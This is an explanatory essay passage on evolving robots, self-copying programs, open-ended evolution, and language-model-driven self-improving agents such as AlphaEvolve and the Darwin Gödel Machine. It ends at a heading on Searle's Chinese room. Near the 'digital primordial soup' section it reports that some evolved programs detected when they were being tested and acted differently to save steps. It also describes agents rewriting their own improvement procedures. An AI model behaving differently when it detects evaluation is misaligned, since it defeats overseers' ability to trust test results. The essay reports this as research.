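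It is less clear whether these robots evolved. According to Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm kept the best designs and "bred" new ones by combining or mutating them. The 2025 preprint instead describes Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the eight numbers, then tries designs that the model predicts will do well. This method does not breed new designs from earlier ones. The team may have changed its method before publishing the final paper in 2026. With either method, a program chose the designs by their scores and people bolted the robots together. Yu and colleagues state that the robots cannot yet add modules to themselves or make copies of themselves.

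### What a physical generation costs

Researchers can avoid the reality gap by testing every generation in the real world, but this takes a long time. Watson and colleagues quote an example from Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff. If a controller needs testing under every combination of five conditions, each with four possible values, it needs 4⁵, or 1,024, trials. At 15 seconds each, the trials take about 4.3 hours. With 100 controllers in each generation, a single robot would need nearly five years to test 100 generations. A hundred robots working in parallel would take 18 days.

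This example covers only testing, because one robot can run all the controllers in turn. If bodies evolve too, someone or something has to build each one.

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, used an industrial robot arm, which they called a mother robot, to build robots by gluing together plastic cubes with motors inside and plain wooden cubes. Each robot's genome had one to five genes, and each gene specified which cube to add, how to turn it, where to glue it and how any motor in it should move. The arm carried each finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. A program kept the genomes of the fastest robots and made the rest of the next generation by mutating or combining genomes, with faster robots more likely to become parents.

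The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500 robot designs. The average speed of the three best robots increased in every experiment:

| Experiment | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 1b, carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 1c, carpet, fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 1d, soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
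| 2, soft foam, fewer building limits | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Experiment 1c is the most informative about bodies because the motor settings could not evolve. The doubling in speed therefore had to come from changes in shape, apart from chance variation between trials. Each set of conditions was run only once, so it is hard to say how much the floor or the other settings mattered.

The program selected robots by a speed score that the researchers had chosen. People took the robots apart after testing and cleaned off the glue, and in experiment 2 they also steadied robots that would otherwise have fallen over during construction. The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* was therefore wrong to describe this work as evolution by natural selection, without human intervention beyond the first command. The arm was also more like a small factory than a "mother", since it never passed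 on its own design and none of its "children" could build anything.

The experiment still showed how often random changes to a genome produce a robot that can't be built or won't work. The program checked every new genome and discarded those that failed, which was about 19% of the time for changes to one-gene genomes and 55% for changes to three-gene genomes. Discarding them took almost no time and no parts, but a self-replicator without such a check would waste both on each failure.

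The arm also limited what could evolve, because it could not lift more than 550 grams or add a cube anywhere except on top. To measure the effect of such limits, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genomes and calculated how diverse the buildable shapes were. With all the limits, the diversity was equivalent to 8.9 equally common types of body. It rose to 23.2 when they dropped the requirement that a robot stay upright during construction, and to 35.6 with no limits. A machine that built its own offspring would face similar limits, which would change if its building tools evolved.

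The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which British and Dutch universities began in 2018, developed a more versatile fabricator. A 3D printer makes a skeleton in the shape the genome specifies, and a robot arm attaches ready-made "organs" such as wheels and sensors. These bodies can vary much more than those built from cubes. As with the cubes, though, the fabricator makes the robots, a program supplies the genomes, and the robots cannot make another fabricator.

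Printing is also slow. A fabricator that needs half a day per robot would take 4,000 days, or about eleven years, to build 80 robots in each of 100 generations, as many individuals as one population had in the maze experiment. Even at ten minutes per robot, it would have to run nonstop for about eight weeks. It would also need 8,000 sets of parts unless someone recycled them.

Researchers can save time by using simulation to reject poor designs and building only the promising ones, as Brodbeck and colleagues suggest. Robots that could build their own offspring would also save time, because the number of builders would grow with the population, but this is the ability that robots most lack. If all the parents worked at once, each building one offspring in half a day, 100 generations would take 50 days instead of eleven years.

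### Robots that pass on their programs

Evolution can also happen without a central program. Watson and colleagues built eight robots that Freitas and Merkle report "reproduce" by sending each other control code. The robots' task was to move towards a light, and an electrified floor powered them so they did not have to stop and recharge. The evolved controllers did better than a hand-designed one, but the robots' bodies did not change.

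The robots copied and mutated their own code, and no central computer ranked them. But the researchers had programmed them so that success at the task affected how well their code spread. This is still breeding by the definition above, although the robots applied the breeder's rule themselves.

Designers can go further and give the robots no task. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, explain that genomes still compete to spread through the population. If robots exchange genomes whenever they meet, for example, a genome that makes its robot meet more of the others has more chances to be passed on, even if nobody rewards robots for meeting.

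Physical robots have probably come closest to natural selection in an experiment by Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022), reported in *Robots as models of evolving systems*. They put 50 wheeled robots on a board of coloured lights about four metres square. The light served as food. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a computer dimmed the board beneath them as they "ate", so they had to keep moving to brighter areas. Each robot had three genes, one for each colour of light, and two copies of each gene. A gene could be on or off, and it contained a number that set how strongly the robot responded to that gene's colour.

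A robot that could not escape from a dark patch "died", meaning it stopped moving and lost its genes. Physics Today's *Evolving robots could optimize chemotherapy* explains that a dead robot revived if two different live robots visited it in turn. Each passed on its genes by infrared signal, and the revived robot had a mixture of the two sets. Genes also mutated, and did so faster in dim light.

Nobody scored these robots or decided which genomes would spread, which answers the third question. A genome spread if the robots carrying it stayed alive and met dead ones. One could object that death was a software rule rather than a real breakdown, and that the researchers had written all the rules. The second objection seems less serious to me than the first, because experimenters also design the conditions in which bacteria evolve.

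A bigger weakness is that the robots had little room to improve, because their genes could only change how they responded to three colours. In steady white light, the population came close to extinction at one intermediate mutation rate. When the lights changed at random, survival was best with the basic mutation rate set to zero, although robots could still mix their parents' genes. Wang and colleagues mainly measured how many robots survived and how diverse their genes were. These results show how selection and mutation affect a population's survival, but are not good evidence that later robots found light better than earlier ones.

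Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their robots cannot build themselves from basic materials. Reviving dead robots was their substitute for birth.

### Bodies that reproduce

Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Things*, describe a more complete experiment. The population would consist of physical objects, with reproduction creating new ones and death removing them. Individuals would reproduce in their own time, without a central program. They call systems like Watson's "weakly embodied", because only the software evolves, and systems in which bodies are born and die "strongly embodied".

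In the 2011 version, evolution could respond to both the environment and a task that people set. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) requires selection by the environment and makes the human task optional. This is closer to natural selection, though it still allows some selective breeding by people.

A later framework from Eiben's group, the Triangle of Life, divides a robot's life at three moments: conception, when a new genome forms; delivery, when the body is complete; and fertility, when the robot becomes able to reproduce. The period before fertility gives a new robot time to learn to use its body. Robots could also pass on what they have learned, which most animals cannot do genetically. In the simulations reported in *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, offspring gained more from inheriting a parent's learned controller when their bodies more closely resembled the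 parent's.

According to Eiben and colleagues, it may also be hard to keep a population of physically reproducing robots from dying out or growing out of control. Evolutionary algorithms don't have this problem, because a program can hold its population at a fixed size, such as 100.

*Towards an Autonomous Evolution of Non-Biological Physical Organisms* (Groß, Magnenat and colleagues, 2009) proposes a system that would meet most of these requirements. Square modules drift on a current of air and stick together in chains. Energy modules collect power from light, interaction modules change how much a chain drags on the ground, and boundary modules stop a chain from growing. A complete chain attracts loose modules along its side, matches each to one of its own, and releases the finished row as a copy. Chains that run out of energy fall apart, and the system doesn't score them. It needs no separate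 genome because the order of the modules is both a chain's body and its description.

The researchers released 150 simulated modules under uniform light. In all ten runs, a few workable chains formed by chance and copied themselves until the supply of modules ran out. In the run described in detail, the population ended as eight identical chains, each with four energy modules and one boundary module. Each module used one unit of energy a second and each energy module collected 1.41, so these chains collected 5.64 units a second and used 5. A chain with two energy modules and one boundary module would have collected 2.82, used 3 and run out of energy.

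After ten simulated hours, the researchers replaced the uniform light with moving patches that covered 58% of the area. An energy module now collected 1.90 units a second in the light and nothing in the dark. The old chains would have needed to spend 66% of their time in the light, and they died out. The most successful new chains had six energy modules, one boundary module and one interaction module. They needed light 70% of the time, but the interaction module increased friction in the light, so they stayed there longer.

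Here selection happens without anyone choosing, and the chains copy themselves. But Groß and colleagues thought that variation had played a very limited role, since only a few chains broke and recombined into new designs. Most successful chains seem to have formed by chance from loose modules rather than descended from slightly different ancestors. This kind of evolution cannot build up complicated designs, because each design has to appear more or less complete.

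The hardware was also much less advanced than the simulation. The team built a module that could float on an air table, attach to others with magnets and stop itself, but it could not collect or share energy.

### Has any robot population done all of it?

No physical robot population has yet combined self-building, inheritance and unguided selection. The experiments each lack at least one of the three:

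| Experiment | Who makes the bodies? | Who introduces the variation? | Who decides what reproduces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack | A printer and people, after evolution has ended | A program | A program, by distance travelled |
| Watson and colleagues | People, in advance | The robots' software | Rules in the robots, by success at a task |
| Brodbeck and colleagues | A robot arm, with human help | A program | A program, by speed |
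| Autonomous Robot Evolution | A printer and a robot arm | A program | A program, by success at a task |
| Yu and colleagues | People, after the search has ended | A program | A program, by quality of movement |
| Wang and colleagues | People, in advance | The robots' software | Nobody |
| Groß and colleagues | The chains themselves, but only in simulation | Chance assembly and breakage | Nobody |

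The self-copying cube robots could not evolve by selection, because their copies had no heritable differences. The swimming balls of frog cells also produced offspring, but the offspring did not inherit their parents' improved shape. Hintze's language models did inherit differences, but they are software, and a surrounding program built them.

Selection should work on robots that build their own offspring as it does on hares, because Price's equation would apply to both. The wheeled robots are evidence that small random changes to a controller can add up to skilled behaviour. The difficulty is getting machines to copy their bodies with heritable differences, over enough generations for selection to have much effect. Simple modules like those of Groß and colleagues will probably do this before anything like a humanoid does, because a module only has to find a partner of the right kind, whereas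 a humanoid would have to assemble thousands of parts.

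## Open-ended evolution in self-copying programs and AI search

A program can copy itself without a supply of motors, chips or cubes. Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of such programs that combine copying, inherited variation and selection, which nobody has yet managed with robots. These populations usually evolve quickly for a while and then produce little that is new. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that evolution can continue without a fixed end and produce more and more capable machines.

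Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms without settling into a final state. This is difficult to turn into a test because someone has to decide what counts as new and how to measure complexity, and no finite run can prove that a process will never stop. One way to check a proposed test is to apply it to a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. The program never repeats itself, but it isn't creative, so a good test should reject it.

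### Novelty and complexity

The simplest criterion is that new things keep appearing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of this kind by Olivier Sigaud and others. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer. The counter passes this test unless the observer doesn't count a larger number as new. Random noise on a television screen also passes.

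Rising complexity sounds like a stricter requirement, but the result depends on the measure. The counter's numbers have seven digits after a million steps and ten after a billion, so they keep getting longer, though more and more slowly. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, explains a rule that excludes such slow growth. A measure f is unbounded only if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time, or

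lim (sup f(t) / t) > 0 as t → ∞.

The number of digits fails because its ratio to the number of steps keeps falling and is only ten in a billion after a billion steps. The printed number passes, since it equals t at step t.

In 2019, Arend Hintze, who later made the self-replicating language models, published a more serious hard case. His simulated agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a genome made up of the instructions "right", "left" and "forward". An agent scores more for crossing squares that few others cross. The genomes became exponentially more complex, measured by how far a computer could compress them, but the agents only walked along more complicated paths. Hintze claimed that the model met every published requirement for open-ended evolution, and concluded that researchers should work on better definitions of complexity and diversity.

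Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness*, disputes that the model met all the requirements. He distinguishes exploratory novelty, which is more of the same, from novelty that opens up new possibilities. The walking agents can only explore, because no path they discover lets them do anything except walk. This is a good reason to reject both Hintze's model and the counter. The distinction's weakness is that people can disagree about whether an innovation is more of the same.

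### Counting how long innovations last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a more objective method, called evolutionary activity statistics. The researcher chooses what to count, such as genes or species. A gene's activity is the number of time steps it has existed, and it drops to zero if the gene dies out. If a population contains three genes that have lasted 100, 40 and 10 steps, its total activity is 150 and its mean activity is 50. The idea is that useful genes last, so a population that keeps acquiring useful genes should have rising activity.

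In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used these statistics to classify evolving systems by whether their adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record fell into the unbounded class, but no artificial system known at the time did.

The raw total can grow even without selection. If the counter's numbers all stay on the page, their total activity after t steps is 1 + 2 + … + t, which grows without limit. Genes can also last by luck. To correct for this, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same number of births and deaths at each step, but with the individuals that reproduce and die picked at random. They subtract the shadow's activity from the real population's. The counter should then score zero, because selection isn't why its numbers last.

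Maley built a series of toy models to find out how little a model needs to pass the test. In the third, parasites spread over a grid of 256 × 256 hosts. Each parasite and host has a genotype of 32 bits, and a parasite can displace a neighbour if its bits match the host's at least as well as the neighbour's do. Diversity, mean activity and new adaptive activity all kept rising until Maley stopped the model with half the hosts occupied. But no parasite could do better than match all 32 bits. New activity was also lower than in the shadow when the model stopped, and Maley had to assume that it would eventually exceed the shadow's. Maley called the models' success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than these statistics measure.

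Later versions of the test are harder to pass. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) simulated creatures that eat each other, in 20 runs of two million steps each. Raw total activity kept growing in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the rest. After they subtracted the shadow, no run passed. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted only genes, and counting species might have given a different result.

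The exception is Geb, a simulated world of competing organisms controlled by neural networks. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system classed as unbounded. Channon later found two weaknesses in the test. In 2019 Geb was still the only system to have passed an improved version of the test.

### Can an observer keep learning from it?

The definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024 does not mention genes or reproduction. A system produces a series of things, which they call artifacts. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts a later one, number T, with an error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

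- **Novelty.** Whatever the observer has seen so far, and however far ahead they look, some artifact still further ahead is harder to predict. For every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the series makes each later artifact easier to predict. For every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E stands for the average over the randomness in the system. A television that shows random noise fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

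Hughes and colleagues do not discuss the counter, but their definition can be applied to it. An observer who has worked out the rule predicts every number exactly, so nothing is novel. The counter is open-ended, however, for an observer who always guesses the last number seen. After seeing t numbers, this observer's guess for the T-th number is wrong by T − t. After ten numbers, the error is 10 for the twentieth number and 20 for the thirtieth, so there is novelty. After fifteen numbers, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 5, so there is learning.

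Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, and argue that human observers matter most. This rules out the counter, because people recognise its pattern almost at once. But a system could then stop counting as open-ended if it got too far ahead of the people watching it. This is awkward for the fourth premise, which predicts exactly such a system.

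The definition also allows for a time limit. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. They also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. AlphaGo can only play Go. A system can therefore be open-ended by this definition without having offspring or becoming more capable in general.

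### Parasites in Tierra

Tom Ray's Tierra came close to natural selection in the strict sense. Ray began around 1990 with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free memory, sometimes with errors. Nobody scored the programs, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mostly old ones.

Shorter programs could copy themselves faster, so they spread. Then a 45-instruction parasite appeared that had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor time of parasites that ran their code. Ray had not programmed any of these behaviours, and their appearance is still one of the best demonstrations that selection among self-copying programs can produce new survival strategies.

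Taylor reports that Tierra produced no further significant innovations after the early ones, and that this result helped start research on open-ended evolution. Maley points out that the first parasites added to the diversity of the population because they used a resource that nothing had used before, other programs' code. Most later innovations instead drove the previous programs extinct.

### How Avida reached a complex function

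Avida, which appeared a few years after Tierra, gives programs more processor time if they perform any of a list of logic operations on the numbers they receive. The extra time lets them copy themselves faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how a complex ability could evolve.

The hardest operation on their list was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, and EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The researchers also rewarded eight simpler operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, they rewarded only EQU, and it did not evolve in any.

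In the line of descent studied most closely, some of the mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they appeared. One of them cut fitness by more than half but was necessary for the step that produced EQU.

The comparison between the two sets of populations is strong evidence that complex functions can evolve if simpler ones are useful along the way. But the researchers had supplied those simpler steps in a list of nine functions. Once a population could perform them all, it had little left to gain except speed.

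### Evolving loops

Von Neumann's cellular automaton had no source of mutations. Hiroki Sayama provided one in 1999 by modifying Langton's self-copying loops. He revised the rules so that loops could often survive collisions, and added a state that dissolves damaged loops and frees the space they occupied. Collisions sometimes change the sequence of signals that describes a loop, and the surviving loop passes the change on to its copies.

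Sayama and Nehaniv note that this world contains no randomness, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. Its rules include no fitness function and no concept of an individual. Small loops copied themselves faster and took over. Later genetic analysis showed that the loops kept evolving long after they reached their smallest size.

Still, the winners were tiny loops that did almost nothing but copy themselves. Sayama and Nehaniv report that nearly all evolving systems of this kind end up dominated by one or a few species.

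### Soups of random code

Tierra and Avida started with self-copying programs written by people. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started instead with programs made of random bytes. Their system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined code and split it back into two. The code could overwrite itself as it ran. Programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and spread, although nothing in the system rewarded copying.

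Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added problems to solve. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche its own polynomial to calculate. The system tested programs on three inputs before letting them interact. A program that failed had a 30% chance of running with a partner, while one that passed had a chance of

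1 − 0.3 × k / 512,

where k is the average number of steps it used, up to a maximum of 512. A program that needed 128 steps therefore had a 92.5% chance. Passing did not copy the program, which still had to overwrite its partner with its own code.

Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve their task. The first copiers to take over were chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As these chains spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Copiers that used a block-copy instruction of only a few bytes then replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. When the researchers removed that instruction from the language, a copying loop evolved instead. Without tasks to solve, the loop did not fully replace the chains even in ten million rounds.

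In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. The system put the test input in a part of the processor's memory that always contained zero during interactions. These programs stopped early if they found a nonzero number there, which saved steps in the test without interrupting their copying.

In one control experiment, Cicala and colleagues replaced the programs' own copying with a built-in procedure that made exact copies. The programs then evolved each solution by fewer different routes, but they solved more of the hard tasks, because they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and never damaged their own copying code. In this system, then, requiring programs to copy themselves made it harder to evolve capable ones.

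### Why artificial evolution stalls

Researchers have proposed several causes, and each has some evidence behind it.

**Poor environments.** Organisms on Earth are a large part of one another's environment, and each new kind creates opportunities for others. Maley adds that life leaves most sunlight unused, while populations in artificial worlds typically fill the space and use up the energy early on. The best experimental evidence comes from Cicala and colleagues. When niches were completely separate, programs solved only the simplest polynomials, those without squares or higher powers. When 5% of interactions were with programs from anywhere in the soup, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones. At 50%, mixing made the harder tasks more difficult to solve.

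However, enriching the environment by hand only raises the limit without removing it. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, will also level off once the agents can handle every kind of terrain it can generate. Sayama and Nehaniv mention suggestions that a changing environment could prevent stalling, but note that this may not work indefinitely.

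In Hintze's model, the gene for "left" can only mean "turn left". Taylor argues that genes should instead describe structures, whose effects depend on the laws of the simulated world. Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 worked this way: their genes specified bodies and control circuits, and swimming or walking emerged from simulated physics.

Earth's physics is as fixed as Tierra's, so the important difference seems to be how much each allows. Atoms can combine into an enormous number of molecules with different properties, while the basic instructions in Tierra always do the same few things. Sayama and Nehaniv describe experiments from 2017 in which changing a cellular automaton's rules along with its state produced unbounded novelty. Those experiments did not involve self-replicators, so they do not show that changing rules would keep evolution going.

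**Brittle encodings.** If most mutations are fatal, a population cannot evolve far from where it started. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, point out that a table of rules cannot change slightly, because each entry either changes or stays the same. They gave every cell its own neural network of 44 numbers, which it could inherit from a living neighbour with small changes. The population sustained itself for 1,000 generations in 20 of 24 long-run set-ups. But settings that made the cells' visible states more diverse made their networks less diverse, and vice versa. Smaller mutations evidently help a population survive, but this experiment gives no reason to think they are enough to make complexity grow.

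**Small scale.** Earth has something like 10³⁰ microbes at any time and has had life for more than three billion years. The Google soup had about half a million programs. Limited computing power can hold evolution back. Sayama (2024), in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, explains that an earlier model could not grow in complexity without limit because he had capped the density of particles to limit the computation needed. Channon, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, found that the most complex individuals could keep getting more complex if he kept enlarging the world and raising the number of neurons allowed.

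Larger populations are not a complete answer. Cicala and colleagues also ran populations of 524,288 programs on one task each, 32 times as many programs as a niche had. Together, these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easiest, and did no better when the system gave credit for nearly correct answers. The connected niches did far better with the same number of programs in total. Even where a larger system does produce more complexity, the growth may be slow. Channon et al. (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, say the most significant remaining challenge is to make complexity grow faster in a system where it keeps increasing with the system's size.

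Poor environments are probably the biggest cause, since changing the environment made the largest difference in both Avida and the soup. The causes also interact, because a richer environment would need more computing power and would not help organisms with brittle descriptions.

### Language models as a source of mutations

A language model can avoid much of the brittleness because it reads a program and proposes a sensible change, such as adding a check for missing files, rather than changing characters at random. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the method to Evolution through Large Models, in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on code to mutate programs.

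Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. A person supplies a starting program and a procedure that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and prompts Gemini models to modify some of the better ones. It runs and scores the new versions, adds the promising ones to the database, and repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by about 1%. Because Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's mutations, the system slightly improved the training of one of its own components.

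No one had made these useful discoveries before. But AlphaEvolve is a form of breeding, because a person sets the goal for each search. The evolving programs do not copy themselves, and multiplying matrices better does not help a program produce descendants. A search ends when it stops finding improvements or when someone stops it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the changes instead.

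Their system evolves coding agents. An agent here is a language model together with the ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools. The model stays the same, and the code evolves. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
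2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

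After 80 rounds, the best agents scored much higher than the first on both SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The 80 rounds took about two weeks on one of the benchmarks.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
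| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gain on SWE-bench is too large to be luck. With 200 tasks, chance would typically move a score of 50% by three or four points. Luck did inflate some scores during the search, as tends to happen when one picks the best of many agents. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set.

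The improvements also worked with models that the search had not used, so they were not specific to one model. They included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, replacing a specific piece of text, and making several attempts and choosing the best. Human engineers had already thought of similar ideas. The best agent the search found did about as well on SWE-bench as the best openly available human-designed agent, and worse than the best private ones.

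Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what caused the progress. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so better agents never modified themselves, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, so a single bad change could hold back everything after it. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through agents that scored lower than their parents, much as the path to EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation.

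### Successors, and what people still fix

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the language model, the benchmark, the archive rules and how parents are selected, and evolution could not change them. Later systems have improved some of these choices or let them evolve.

A high-scoring agent may have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from later in 2025, guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this productivity exactly could do what a Gödel machine does, but in practice the system can only estimate it. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned instead of each relying on its own line of descent.

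*Hyperagents* (2026) goes furthest towards letting the system change how it improves. The original system used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. This procedure was designed for coding tests, so it was of limited use elsewhere. In the new system, agents can rewrite the procedure too, which has brought gains in several fields. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes the results as "fully open-ended systems".

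That is too generous, because people still choose the tasks and how to score them. A benchmark score of 50% can at most double, and once agents solve every task, the scores no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones, so selection based on those scores stops. Avida's list of nine operations has the same limit, though its tasks are easier.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) identifies a more abstract limit. If the model and all other outside resources stay fixed, one program with access to the same resources could simulate the entire search, however large the archive grows, so the search cannot solve any problem that no single program with those resources could solve. This limit has little practical importance, since it concerns what is computable at all, not how fast or how well an agent works. A simulation of all life on Earth would have the same limit.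 The limit does not apply if the agents can get new information from their surroundings.

By the simplest criterion, continued novelty, the Darwin Gödel Machine was open-ended for as long as it ran. It probably also met Hughes and colleagues' definition for a couple of weeks, at least loosely, since a programmer could follow the changes and learn from them but not predict them all. Eighty agents are far too few to tell from activity statistics whether innovation would have continued or levelled off. Among artificial systems, only Geb has a good claim to passing the stricter version of the activity statistics test, and its organisms became more complex without becoming useful for anything outside their world.

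The fourth premise is therefore unproven, but the evidence does not rule it out. Evolution in software has repeatedly produced abilities that nobody designed, but in almost every case it then ran out of things to discover in the world people had built for it. Language models make each step much more productive, and they can work on real problems, which are far more varied than polynomials. The most important part the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change was its language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the program that trains the model, but they did not try this because of the cost.

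## Whether matching behaviour is enough or the brain must be copied

The argument's fifth premise is that machines should be judged by their behaviour, so a machine can count as capable even if it doesn't copy a brain. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picked parents partly by how many programming tasks they solved, regardless of whether they solved them as a human programmer would.

People who dispute this often run three questions together:

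- What can the machine do?
- Does it work in the way a brain does?
- Does it understand what it is doing, or feel anything?

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, by a method no brain uses, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Someone who needs to multiply numbers only has to know what the calculator can do.

In this argument, capability means what a system can reliably do over a stated range of tasks, however it works inside. Half of the premise, that matching behaviour is enough for capability, is therefore true by definition. The other half is the empirical claim that machines unlike brains can do the things people care about, such as research, engineering or assembling a robot, and it could turn out false for some of them.

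The definition suits the argument because the conclusion is about effects. A machine that designed better motors than any engineer would give us better motors even if it understood nothing. The definition would be poor for other purposes, such as deciding whether it is wrong to switch a machine off. That depends partly on whether the machine can feel, which its behaviour may not show.

### The case for behaviour

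In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. That had come true by 2025 at the latest, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that when the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human in 73% of five-minute tests.

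Passing the Turing test is evidence that a machine can pass for human in a short conversation, not that it can build anything. We learn even less from a failure because, as Turing accepted, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. For example, a machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it was a machine by being too good at arithmetic.

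Turing also answered the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, nobody could know that another person thinks, since the only way to be certain would be to be that person. This reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who counts the similarity between other people's brains and their own as part of the evidence that other people have minds.

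In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that machines may come to exceed human intelligence and then design still more intelligent machines. He avoids the dispute by defining "intelligence", for this argument, as behaviour and dispositions to behave, which are what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. He chooses this definition because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

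Chalmers doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either. He needs one ability, such as programming, that helps machines create successors with more of that ability, and another ability that people care about and that improves along with it. Which abilities improve together is a factual question. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would improve this way than the ability to be happy.

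Evolution gives a further reason to concentrate on behaviour, because selection acts on machines through what they do. Two robots that moved, repaired themselves and built offspring in the same way, using the same resources, would be equally fit whatever went on inside them. Internal workings matter when they change the resources a robot needs, so a controller that uses more energy, or has a longer description that is harder to copy, puts its robot at a disadvantage. Selection therefore favours efficient ways of producing useful behaviour, and the brain's way need not be the most efficient for a machine made of chips and motors.

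### Searle's Chinese room

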